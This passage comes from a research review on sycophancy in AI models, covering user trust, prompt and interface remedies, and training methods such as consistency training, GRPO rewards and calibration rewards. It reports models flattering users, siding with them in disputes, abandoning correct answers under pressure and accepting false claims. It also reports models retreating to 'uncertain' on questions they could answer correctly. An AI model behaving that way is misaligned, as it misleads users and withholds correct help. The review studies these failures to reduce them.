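Even clinicians do not always benefit from AI assistance. Bean and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In another study they cite, AI assistance did not make radiologists better at reading chest X-rays. These results come from older systems, and clinicians may gain more or less from current ones.

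#### Simulated users

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results varied less and only weakly predicted the real results. Standard medical exam questions predicted the real results no better. These findings are a reason for caution about the pushback experiments, many of which used scripted users or had a second model write the objections. Such tests can show that an assistant gives way to a particular message, but real users may send different messages and use the replies differently.

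### Agreement and trust

In the experiments so far, people received answers to questions on which most had no firm opinion. When people already have a view, an assistant can gain their trust by agreeing with it. The main evidence for this comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which concerns personal conflicts rather than facts.

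Cheng and colleagues first gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had voted that the writer was at fault in each of these posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average. The votes reflect the standards of a single, mostly American community, but the disagreement is large.

Two experiments then tested how such replies affect people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a reply that took their side or one that didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat with an assistant that the researchers had set up to be either agreeable or not. Participants rated themselves on a scale from 1 to 7.

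| Effect of the agreeable assistant | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right people thought they were | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People also rated the agreeable replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again. The effects were smaller for people's own conflicts, perhaps because they already knew so much about what had happened that one reply had less influence.

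For the imagined dispute, the researchers also wrote the replies in either a human-like or a machine-like style. Agreement had an effect in both styles, so removing warm language from an assistant would do little to keep users from becoming too sure of themselves if its replies still took their side. This complements the Oxford Internet Institute's finding that training models for warmth makes them less accurate.

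There are good reasons not to apply these results directly to factual questions. Whether someone behaved badly in a quarrel is a matter of judgement, and a reply that agrees may seem like a second opinion from somebody fair. A claim about a date or a drug can be right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, and the user can look it up. People may also care less about being right about Lincoln's successor than in an argument with a friend. The experiments show that agreement can make people surer and more trusting, but the size of the effect could be quite different for factual beliefs.

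### Citations and trusted names

A citation should help with the difficulty that Steyvers and colleagues measured, but only if readers who can't judge an answer open its source. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, participants said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but the logs recorded a click on only 31% to 35%. Some participants may have counted reading the link titles as reading the sources. One said they took an answer to be right when a link's title matched it.

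In the survey for AOP, the publishers' body, only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link, and this gap between reported and actual clicking suggests that even that figure is too high. Participants in a paid experiment also have more reason to click than someone who wants a quick answer at home.

The name of a cited source can affect how much people trust an answer, even if they never open the source. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports further results from the AOP survey of 1,000 people in the UK. More than 90% of respondents trusted the answer when they completely trusted the cited source, compared with about 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted it and about 10% when they completely distrusted it. Almost half of those who trusted a source said they would click at least one link, but 32% of those who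 trusted it completely said they would stop at the answer.

These figures suggest that a respected outlet's name could make a wrong answer more believable, but respondents only described their own habits and did not judge false answers attributed to well-known outlets. Some people may also be more trusting of both news outlets and assistants, which would explain part of the pattern. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) cites more direct evidence from an experiment by Ding and colleagues, in which citations could raise trust even when they only weakly supported the answer.

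In the Stanford news test, models that cited sources more often were not clearly more accurate, so giving an answer more credit because it has citations could mislead people. The AOP survey also found that 37% of respondents did not realise that AI tools can make up information or sources, and those people have little reason to check a citation.

BBC and Ipsos' *Trusted News* reports that 35% of UK adults think the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. An assistant that attributes a false statement to an outlet may therefore damage trust in the outlet's accurate reporting.

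An answer can also appeal to authority without linking to a source. Biswas and Lin analysed saved conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity up to 2025. Of 368,644 answers that made a checkable claim and received a relevant reply, software flagged 31.9% as appealing to research, experts or another authority, while 1.3% contained a written web address. Only about two-thirds of the flagged cases were real appeals to authority, which lowers the share to about 21%, not counting any the software missed. The saved records may also have lost links that users saw on screen. Even allowing generously for both problems, phrases like "studies show" are probably much more common than links to the studies.

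### From a confident error to a more insistent user

Together, these findings suggest a possible feedback loop in which the assistant states an error confidently, the user becomes surer of it and so presses the assistant harder, and that pressure makes the assistant more likely to agree.

A user who has accepted an assistant's error has nothing to object to, so they can only put pressure on an assistant later, in a new chat, with a different assistant, or after the first one has corrected itself. For example, someone who learned from one assistant that Grant came straight after Lincoln might state it to the next one as a fact. The loop could also start with the user's own mistake, if the assistant endorses it and the user returns more certain than before.

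| Step | Who measured it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Confident wording makes people surer that an answer is right | Steyvers and colleagues | Whether the belief outlasts the question |
| Agreement makes people surer that they are right | Cheng and colleagues | Whether this holds for factual beliefs |
| Surer people state their claims more firmly to an assistant | None of these researchers | The whole step |
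| Firmer claims sway the assistant more | Seo and colleagues | Whether this holds for current commercial assistants |

Biswas and Lin come closest to observing the missing step, because they recorded how real users responded to answers. They used a language model to classify each relevant reply as accepting the answer, checking it (as in "Are you sure?") or challenging it. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers. The ratio of challenges to acceptances was 8% higher after confident wording than otherwise, while checking did not clearly change. After uncertain wording, the ratio of checks to acceptances was 10% higher, and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 4% higher.

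Confident wording therefore does not seem to stop users from challenging answers, but these small differences are weak evidence about the loop because the researchers did not measure what users believed or whether the answers were right. A user who challenges a confident answer may have spotted an error or may be defending their own mistake. Users who privately checked an answer and were satisfied would count as accepting it.

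In the same records, users followed a challenge with another challenge 34.6% of the time, compared with 10.1% after an acceptance. Most of this 24.6-point gap arose because some conversations contain far more disputes than others. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the exchanges within each conversation, a gap of 18.3 points remained, so about 6 points depend on the order. If each reply made users much more insistent, the order should matter more than this. But shuffling can't detect a process that makes a whole conversation more argumentative, or anything that carries over from one conversation to another.

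None of these researchers followed the same people through the whole loop, so the measured steps can't simply be multiplied together. Users who become surer after a confident answer may not be the ones who argue, and some may check the claim elsewhere before they repeat it. A direct test would give people the same wrong answer in either confident or doubtful wording, measure how strongly they believed it, and then have them discuss the question with a second assistant that had started from the correct answer. If people who had seen the confident version stated the error more firmly, and the second assistant abandoned the correct answer more often with them, the experiment would show the whole loop in the same people.

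## Improving reliability through prompts, search and interface design

Developers and users can change how an assistant behaves without retraining the model, by rewording the instructions or the question, adding documents to the input, or changing what the product shows on screen. Any of these changes can improve the score on one measure while making the assistant worse overall, so a fair test needs at least five measures.

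| Measure | Failure it detects |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on neutral questions | The assistant gets more ordinary questions wrong |
| Regressive flips | The assistant gives up correct answers |
| Valid corrections accepted | The assistant ignores users who are right |
| Answerable questions still answered | The assistant says "I don't know" when it could have answered |
| Users' ratings and task success | People dislike the assistant, or decide no better with it |

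A test that counts only regressive flips, in which an assistant abandons a correct answer, can rank an assistant that ends up less accurate above a better one. Suppose two assistants each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user then disputes every right answer and corrects every wrong one. The first assistant never changes its answers, so it has no regressive flips, but it also accepts none of the 20 valid corrections and stays at 80. The second gives up 5% of its correct answers and accepts 70% of the valid corrections, so it loses 4 answers, gains 14 and finishes at 90.

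Researchers should report ratings and task success separately because one can rise while the other falls. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated agreeable replies higher. In the trial of Copilot's medical answers, the version that expressed doubt in the first person made people more accurate, but they were less keen to use it.

### Asking instead of telling

A wrong opinion in the user's message lowered accuracy in the experiments on claim framing, so an obvious remedy is to remove the opinion before the model answers. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Ask Don't Tell* at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They had GPT-5 write 40 yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They also turned each question into ten assertions,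 some for the claim and some against it. The assertions were plain statements, beliefs ("I believe that...") or convictions ("I am convinced that..."), and half of the beliefs and convictions were in the third person ("the user believes that...").

GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 messages ten times. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the replies for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15, with up to three points each for excessive agreement, flattery, avoiding disagreement, fitting the user's preferences and seeking validation. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to assertions of the same underlying claims scored 24 percentage points higher on the scale. Convictions produced the highest scores, followed by beliefs and then plain statements, and first-person messages produced higher scores than third-person ones.

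The researchers then tried three remedies on the assertions. In the first, the system prompt told the model to restate the user's message as a question and answer that. In the second, a separate model rewrote the message as a question, and the answering model received only the question. In the third, the model was instructed to respond "without being sycophantic". The percentages below, calculated from their statistical model's coefficients, show how much each remedy lowered the odds that a reply would score above any given point on the scale.

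| Remedy | Reduction in the odds of a higher sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| A separate model rewrites the message as a question | 81% |
| The same model restates the message as a question | 62% |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 46% |

Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" lowered the odds by about 21%, compared with 50% for the instruction in the same test.

Rewriting by a separate model probably works best because the answering model never receives the user's opinion and so can't defer to it. This also prevents the model from using opinions that are correct, and the study did not measure how often users were right. The median sycophancy score was only 1 out of 15, so many replies were barely sycophantic to begin with. The two graders also differed considerably in how harshly they scored, and each graded some of its own replies.

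The larger limitation is that the questions had no correct answers, so the study shows that rewording prompts makes replies less flattering and agreeable, but not that it makes them more accurate. The web version of the study, the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, acknowledges this limitation and suggests testing factual prompts next.

Factual tests support part of the idea. In the claim-framing study, models gave up about a fifth of their correct answers when the user added a wrong opinion, so leaving the opinion out would have kept those answers. In *Analysis of Sycophancy Across Questioning Styles*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University (Alonso Cancela, 2026), Llama-3.3-70B answered "Once" when asked how many times a cat can die, but "Nine" when the user claimed that leading experts agreed on nine. Across 676 questions about common misconceptions, claims of consensus or authority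 and accusations of bias reliably made two of the three models less truthful. Elaborate arguments without evidence often had the opposite effect.

Rewording a user's claim as a question may still leave the mistake in it. For example, "I'm convinced Grant came straight after Lincoln" becomes "Did Grant come straight after Lincoln?", which still names Grant. In EcoEval, wrong numbers influenced the models even inside questions of the form "Is it true that...?" An open question, "Who came straight after Lincoln?", removes the name. A developer who wants to apply this remedy to facts should therefore test rewriting messages as open questions.

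### Instructions against sycophancy

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, tested an instruction to resist users' false beliefs on 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese search queries. Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, each with reasoning switched on and off, answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" without searching the web. In one condition, the user stated a belief. In the other, the prompt reported the same belief and told the model not to accommodate it unless it was factually true. The table shows how the instruction changed the replies, in percentage points.

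| Model | Reasoning | Correct answers, user wrong | Wrong answers, user wrong | Correct answers, user right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Off | +2.7 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| Qwen | On | +7.2 | −7.9 | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek | Off | −0.1 | −6.3 | −3.3 |
| DeepSeek | On | −3.2 | −4.1 | −6.7 |
| Doubao | Off | −4.3 | −9.3 | −10.2 |
| Doubao | On | −4.5 | +0.4 | −3.6 |

When users were wrong, the instruction reduced wrong answers in five of the six settings, but only Qwen gave more correct answers. DeepSeek and Doubao answered "uncertain" more often instead. With reasoning off, each switched to "uncertain" on more than a fifth of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Counting only agreement with false beliefs would have made both models appear to improve.

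When users were right, the instruction lowered accuracy in every setting, so it can help overall only if users are wrong often enough. For Qwen with reasoning, it raised accuracy by 7.2 points when users were wrong and lowered it by 6.6 points when they were right, so more than 48% of the stated beliefs would have to be wrong for a net gain. Few products have users who are wrong that often, except perhaps on questions about popular myths. For DeepSeek and Doubao, the instruction would not raise accuracy however often users were wrong.

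With reasoning on, Qwen's accuracy had been 71.0% when the user was right and 56.1% when the user was wrong. The instruction changed these to 64.4% and 63.3%, so Qwen's answers almost stopped depending on the user's belief. That is sensible if users are guessing, but it discards useful information when they know something.

More uncertainty can still be worthwhile where errors are serious. When users were wrong, Doubao without reasoning gave 4.3 fewer correct answers per hundred but also 9.3 fewer wrong ones, a reasonable tradeoff for a question about a medicine. When users were right, it gave 10.2 fewer correct answers and 5.3 fewer wrong ones.

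Some of this uncertainty may have come from another part of the prompt. Along with the instruction, Liu and colleagues added rules for each reply, including one to answer "uncertain" if the model lacked confidence or reliable information. The prompt without the instruction had no such rules. Testing the rules and the instruction separately would show which made the models more cautious.

#### Considering the opposite claim

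In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) compared a bare instruction, "Do not be sycophantic," with a more elaborate prompt on 500 debate questions, such as whether video games make kids smarter. They measured how much more often six models answered "yes" when the user leaned toward yes than when the user leaned toward no. The bare instruction reduced this difference in Claude Sonnet 4.6 but increased it in Llama 4 Scout, and it made Claude Haiku 4.5 more likely to disagree with whatever the user suggested. It helped least when users sounded certain, which is when the models were most sycophantic.

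The elaborate prompt contained ten worked examples in which the model identified what the user was suggesting, considered what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, reasoned from general knowledge, stated what it would answer if it ignored the user's assumption, and gave a final answer. This prompt brought the difference close to zero in most of the models. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to answer against users' suggestions, overcorrected further. With the most confident users, it answered "yes" less than half as often when they leaned toward yes as when they leaned toward no.

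Bhalla and Gligorić also gave Claude Sonnet evidence for or against a claim, and the model still responded to that evidence under the elaborate prompt. The check matters because a prompt could otherwise succeed by making the model ignore everything the user writes. But they ran it on only one model. Debate questions also have no answer key, so the result doesn't show whether the prompt preserves correct factual answers.

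The comparison also favoured the elaborate prompt, which let the models write out their reasoning, while the bare instruction allowed only a one-word answer. In Lee's experiments, letting small models reason at greater length was enough to turn a harmful objection into a helpful one. A fairer comparison would allow the same amount of reasoning under both prompts.

Step-by-step reasoning can also lead a model to agree with a user who is wrong. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested 1,000 questions that a model had answered incorrectly, with a user tentatively suggesting the right answer. Llama 2 accepted 75.2% of these corrections when it reasoned step by step, but it did poorly at resisting false suggestions with the same method. The researchers attribute this to the model finding justifications for whatever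 the user proposes.

### Documents under pressure

A source document gives an assistant grounds to keep its answer when a user disagrees, but the user can dispute the document too. In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (March 2026) tested whether supplying evidence keeps a model from changing its answer under pressure. They used 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, a scientific review for Congress in which experts rate their confidence in each finding as very high, high, medium or low. They asked 19 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to give the experts' rating for each claim.

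Some prompts contained only the claim. Others added a summary of the evidence, then a description of research gaps, and finally the experts' explanation of their confidence. The user either asked neutrally or pushed for a wrong rating by asserting it, questioning the right one or citing other researchers. The table gives the percentage of correct ratings when the user cited other researchers.

| Model | Claim only | With evidence | With evidence and research gaps | With the explanation of confidence as well |
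|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |

Without user pressure, more context generally made the models more accurate. Under pressure, the evidence summary made Mistral and Qwen more accurate but Llama and Gemma less accurate. Adding a description of research gaps lowered accuracy further for Llama and Gemma, perhaps because the gaps gave them a reason to agree with a doubtful user.

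The explanation of confidence helped all four models, but it describes the rating in the assessment's standard terms, so the models only had to find the answer in the text. This fits Tran's finding that retrieval helps only if the passage contains the answer. Even with the answer available, the models were wrong in 41% to 53% of cases when the user disagreed.

Two details of the design make the results harder to interpret. The users' messages ended with "Please rate it accordingly", so a model that changed its rating may have been following an instruction rather than reassessing the evidence. Also, 54% of the claims were rated "high", so a model could score 54% by always giving that answer. Gemma-3-270M, the smallest model, scored 54.2% on the bare claims both with and without an appeal to authority, probably because it gave nearly the same answer every time.

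#### Evidence presented as an opinion

A document can also help a model correct an error, though the effect depends on how the user introduces it. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models a relevant text after they had answered incorrectly. They introduced the text with either "Here is a reference note" or "I think".

On average across four sets of questions, the models corrected 54% to 64% of their errors when given the text as a reference note, and 40% to 56% when the user presented it as an opinion. The drop was largest, at 21 to 36 percentage points, in a test of checking claims against evidence. On common misconceptions, the models corrected fewer than a fifth of their errors with either framing.

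Models have some reason to give more weight to a reference note than to a user's recollection, but this test worded the evidence identically in both cases, and how convincing a passage is depends mostly on the passage itself. The difference suggests that a product should mark pasted text and search results as documents, so that the model doesn't treat them as the user's views.

#### When search helps

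With search, the assistant has to find the right document first, because a page without the answer can spoil a correct reply. Let a be the share of questions the assistant gets right without search, and h the share of searches that return a passage containing the answer. Suppose such a passage repairs 70% of wrong answers and spoils no correct ones, while other passages repair nothing and spoil 40% of correct answers. These rates are roughly what Tran measured in small models. Then:

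Answers repaired = (1 − a) × h × 0.7

Answers spoiled = a × (1 − h) × 0.4

For an assistant that is right 80% of the time on its own, search improves accuracy only if more than about 70% of searches find the answer. For one that is right half the time, 36% is enough. Commercial assistants are probably better at ignoring irrelevant pages, which would lower both thresholds, but the more accurate assistant would still need a higher share of successful searches. Search helps most with questions the model can't answer from memory, and the Stanford test showed this most clearly for same-day news. On well-known facts, a poor search can lower accuracy.

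### What the product shows and remembers

An interface should make users less likely to accept wrong answers (over-reliance) without making them more likely to reject right ones (under-reliance). In the Copilot trial, doubt expressed in the first person achieved this, which warnings rarely do.

The scores and highlighting that Villavicencio and colleagues tested have a weaker record. Where people opened fewer links because of the scores, they presumably saved time but also lost their best chance of catching a mistake. A display that appears to show whether an answer needs checking has to be accurate. If the model's confidence is a poor guide to its errors, a plain sentence that leaves the reader somewhat wary may be safer than a precise number.

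Source links don't provide much protection by themselves, since people in the Copilot trial opened them for only about a third of answers. A product could put the supporting sentence next to the claim, so that people can check it in a few seconds without opening a new page. That would help most with errors people can spot by reading the passage. It would help less with outdated pages, and a convincing quotation could make people trust a weak source.

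Designers could also add a prompt to reconsider, directed at either the assistant or the user. A button for asking the assistant to check its answer challenges that answer without giving a reason, which can make an accurate assistant abandon more correct answers than it gains. Prompting the user to pause avoids this risk, and the Copilot trial gives some reason to expect a benefit, because general caution accounted for most of the gain from first-person doubt. However, it would take up the user's time even when the answer is correct.

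Designers can also choose whether a product stores what a user believes and adds it to later conversations, as some already do. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that stored information corrected models as readily as it misled them. When a simulated user's stored beliefs were right, models that were initially wrong switched to the correct answer in 38% to 43% of cases on science questions and 72% to 87% on moral questions. Turning memory off would therefore prevent some corrections as well as some errors.

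Storing how a disagreement ended may work better. When the simulated users accepted a correction, later sycophancy fell sharply in every system tested. A memory that records only "the user believes Grant followed Lincoln" could lead the assistant to repeat the mistake months after the user had stopped believing it.

### Habits for users

The best-supported habit is to ask an open question, such as "Who became president after Lincoln?", without including the expected answer, so that the assistant has no suggestion to agree with. Users who already have an answer in mind can compare it with the reply. A match is some evidence that both are right, whereas an assistant that agrees with an answer the user has already stated may be doing little more than repeating it. The drawback is that the assistant can't benefit from a correct suggestion, but the user can still offer one in the next message.

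When a reply looks wrong, giving the assistant evidence works better than insisting it is wrong. Ma and colleagues' results suggest pasting in a passage and presenting it as a source, without "I think" in front of it. The passage should contain the disputed fact.

*Not One Belief* showed that asking "Are you sure?" is a poor way to check a name or date. Objections like this, which give no reason for doubt, are more useful for problems the assistant can work through, such as a calculation, provided the user lets it write out the steps. If the assistant changes a name or date after such an objection, the user should treat both answers as unconfirmed and look the fact up elsewhere.

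Adding "don't be sycophantic" to an assistant's saved instructions is harder to recommend, because it made some models more agreeable, some more contrarian and some less willing to answer, and users can't easily tell which has happened. For an important decision, users can open the cited page and find the exact figure, its date and the country it applies to. This is slower but doesn't depend on how the assistant responds to instructions.

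## Improving reliability through training

Instructions and interface changes help only in the products that apply them. Training changes the model's weights, which affects its behaviour in every conversation. It carries similar risks, since a model can learn to resist pressure by ignoring its users or to avoid errors by rarely answering.

### Examples in which the user's opinion doesn't matter

Wei, Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced an early method in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023). They turned labelled texts from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as "'This movie is great' expresses positive sentiment". They then added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with each claim, and trained Google's Flan-PaLM models to give the true answer whatever the user thought.

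In one study, researchers prepared the training data by removing every claim that the model judged wrongly when no user gave an opinion. If a model can't tell whether a claim is true, the correct answer will seem to agree with the user at random, and the model may learn to answer at random too. A model with 62 billion parameters behaved erratically when trained without this filter and almost perfectly when trained with it.

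The main test used 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected nearly all of them when asked neutrally, but tended to accept them when the user agreed with them. After training, the larger models rejected them in both cases, and their scores on general benchmarks did not fall. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, began to accept every false sum.

Wei and colleagues did not test true sums, because the models could not reliably recognise them even without a user's opinion. A model that rejected every sum would therefore have passed the test. By design, the opinions in the training data also gave no information about the correct answer, whereas real users are often right. In the claim-framing study, a correct opinion from the user fixed about half of the models' wrong answers, and a model that learned to ignore opinions completely would lose that benefit.

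#### Training a model on its own neutral answers

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) describe a later method that doesn't require an answer key. They asked a model a plain question and saved its reply. They then added a user's preference for a wrong option ("I like answer A, but what do you think?") and trained the model to give the saved reply to this version too. In a variant, they trained the model's internal states on the second version to match those on the plain question.

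Both versions made four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, more resistant to wrong suggestions. Accuracy on the plain questions held steady or rose slightly. Training on the model's own replies gave better results overall than training on replies from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The sycophancy test contained only wrong suggestions, so it couldn't show whether a model had stopped accepting correct ones. When the model's neutral answer is wrong, the method still trains it to repeat that answer after a user makes a suggestion, which could make the error harder to correct.

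### Separate rewards for pressure and evidence

To test their proposal for separate rewards, Mohsin and colleagues wrote two sets of evidence for each of 800 questions, supporting opposite answers. When the question was whether governments should introduce a universal basic income, one set came from trials with good results and the other from studies of the cost and the effect on work. The user always favoured the policy, so the evidence in the prompt contradicted the user half of the time. The user spoke as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate.

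The model first answered from each set of evidence without any pressure. These answers became the standard for the reward, and a separate language model judged whether each new reply agreed with or contradicted them.

| Reward term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Pressure resistance (R_p) | The reply does not contradict the unpressured answer |
| Context fidelity (R_c) | The reply supports the unpressured answer |
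| Position consistency (R_pos) | The reply follows the evidence when it goes against the user |
| Agreement penalty (R_g) | The reply hedges or supports the user's claim |
| Factual correctness (R_q) | The same calculation as R_c, for mathematics and physics only |

For factual questions, the total reward is:

R = αR_q + βR_c + γR_p + εR_pos − δR_g

The Greek letters are fixed weights. R_q and R_c are equal, so the first two terms combine into (α + β)R_c and the reward has four distinct parts. The "correctness" term compares the reply with the model's own earlier answer, not with an answer key.

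The researchers first trained each model on the unpressured answers, then used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes several replies to the same prompt (four in this case). The scorer grades them, and training makes the above-average replies more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

Under the strongest claims of authority, Llama-3.1-8B kept its position in 95% of factual replies before training, 81% after the first stage and 97% after the second. The first stage used good examples without pressure, which evidently did not teach the model to withstand it.

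#### Why the gain on follow-up objections is small

The researchers then tested five models on two kinds of pressure absent from the training data. In one, the user suggested a wrong answer with the question. In the other, the user expressed doubt after the model answered. The table gives the sycophancy rates before and after training.

| Model | Wrong answer suggested first | "Are you sure?" afterward |
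|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5% → 55.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 78.1% → 61.2% | 4.7% → 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.3% → 64.1% | 6.2% → 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.4% → 53.1% | 1.8% → 0.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 74.8% → 58.9% | 3.1% → 0.9% |

Training reduced how often models gave in to suggested answers by 16 to 17 percentage points. It reduced how often they gave in to follow-up doubt by at most about 4 points, but that rate was already very low. In relative terms, training removed 61% to 74% of the follow-up failures in the four models that had any, and only 20% to 23% of the failures with suggested answers. All five models still gave in to a suggested answer more than half the time.

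The low starting rates are surprising. In Tran's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 71 of 119 correct answers when the user said the answer was wrong, compared with 1.8% here. Tran's message was blunter, and small changes in wording and format can have large effects, but a test that untrained models almost never fail can't measure how well training protects against objections. The sample was also only 200 questions, so a fall from 4.7% to 1.2% amounts to about seven answers. Some of the rates, such as 78.1%, aren't possible if the researchers scored each of 200 questions once, so the exact figures call for some caution.

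The training might not carry over well to objections made after a model has answered, because it always placed the user's claim in the same message as the question. A proper test would need objections that often make untrained models change their answers.

#### What the training may cost

On factual questions where the evidence supported the user, Llama-3.1-8B kept its position slightly more often after training (98.4%, up from 97.9%), so it had not learned to contradict users automatically. However, the researchers did not test whether a user could still correct a wrong answer that the model gave from memory. The agreement penalty applies even when the user is right, though the other terms have the opposite effect.

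That penalty also discourages hedging. It was meant to stop vague replies that avoid taking a position, and those replies returned when the penalty was removed. But first-person expressions of doubt helped people avoid errors in the Copilot trial, and a model trained with the penalty might express doubt less often even when it has good reason to.

### Where in training to intervene

Much of the problem may start before developers introduce rewards, late in training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares versions of three open model families, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, saved after each stage of training. Sycophancy appeared to arise mainly in pretraining and in supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which developers train on example questions with ideal answers. This fits what Chen and colleagues found about attention heads. If so, cleaner preference data alone would leave much of the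 sycophancy in place.

*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) describes an experiment that added an internal signal associated with sycophancy to a model during supervised fine-tuning, then removed it afterward. If the signal is already present, training is less likely to build the same tendency into the weights. In a model with 35 billion parameters, this lowered the sycophancy rate by 53.5 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. When the added signal was stronger, a low rate could simply mean that the answers had deteriorated, so the researchers also had to check answer quality.

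Training only a few of a model's neurons carries a similar risk. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) warns that it is easy to train them too much or too little, which can make the model forget other things it had learned. The method has not been tried on conversations with several turns, where users raise objections.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward for correctness alone ignores how sure the model sounds. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after each answer and changed the reward to:

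R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term, called the Brier score, penalizes stating a confidence far from the outcome.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 90% confidence, it receives a reward of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, for an average of 0.6 × 0.99 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.27. If it states 60%, it receives 0.84 or −0.36, for an average of 0.36. If it states 30%, the average is again 0.27.

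If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is smallest when q equals p, so the model maximizes its reward by stating its confidence accurately. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A reward for calibration alone would not encourage this choice, since a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence.

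Training that rewards correct answers and penalizes inaccurate confidence needs a bounded penalty. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and an honest 50% confidence would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which would score 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. For many of the questions, they removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets, including trivia, science and mathematics.

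| Training | Correct | Calibration error | Correct, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

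The model trained only for correctness had the same calibration error as a model that always states 100% confidence. If 63% of such a model's answers are right, the error is 0.37. The trained model's confidence was also useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. With the new reward, a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one in 69% of pairs, and accuracy fell by less than one point.

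The improvement carried over only partly to new tasks, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still large, at 21 points. Someone who relied on the model's stated confidence on those tasks would often be misled. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the researchers first trained the model on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This gave the best calibration but lowered accuracy on other tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

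Replies also became longer, at 249 tokens compared with 92, because the model wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty. Skipping the analysis cut the length to 113 tokens and raised the calibration error only to 0.09. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty still left the error at 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the training.

In these tests, the model answered single questions and no user objected to its answers. Tran found that a model's stated confidence could fall after a valid correction, and the same might happen with a model trained with this reward. The researchers also did not test whether the better-calibrated confidence numbers helped people decide which answers to accept.

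### Rewarding "I don't know"

A model can also learn to abstain when it is unsure of an answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained it with GRPO, which reinforces replies that score above the average of their group. If a group contains an abstention and a wrong answer, the average is −0.5, so abstaining becomes more likely. If a group contains two correct answers, an abstention and a wrong answer, the average is 0.25, so abstaining becomes less likely. The model therefore learns to abstain mainly on questions it rarely answers correctly.

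For comparison, the researchers trained another copy with a reward of −1 for anything except a correct answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B as shares of all questions, averaged over four question sets.

| Training | Documents supplied | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Correctness only | No | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
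| TruthRL | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| No further training | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
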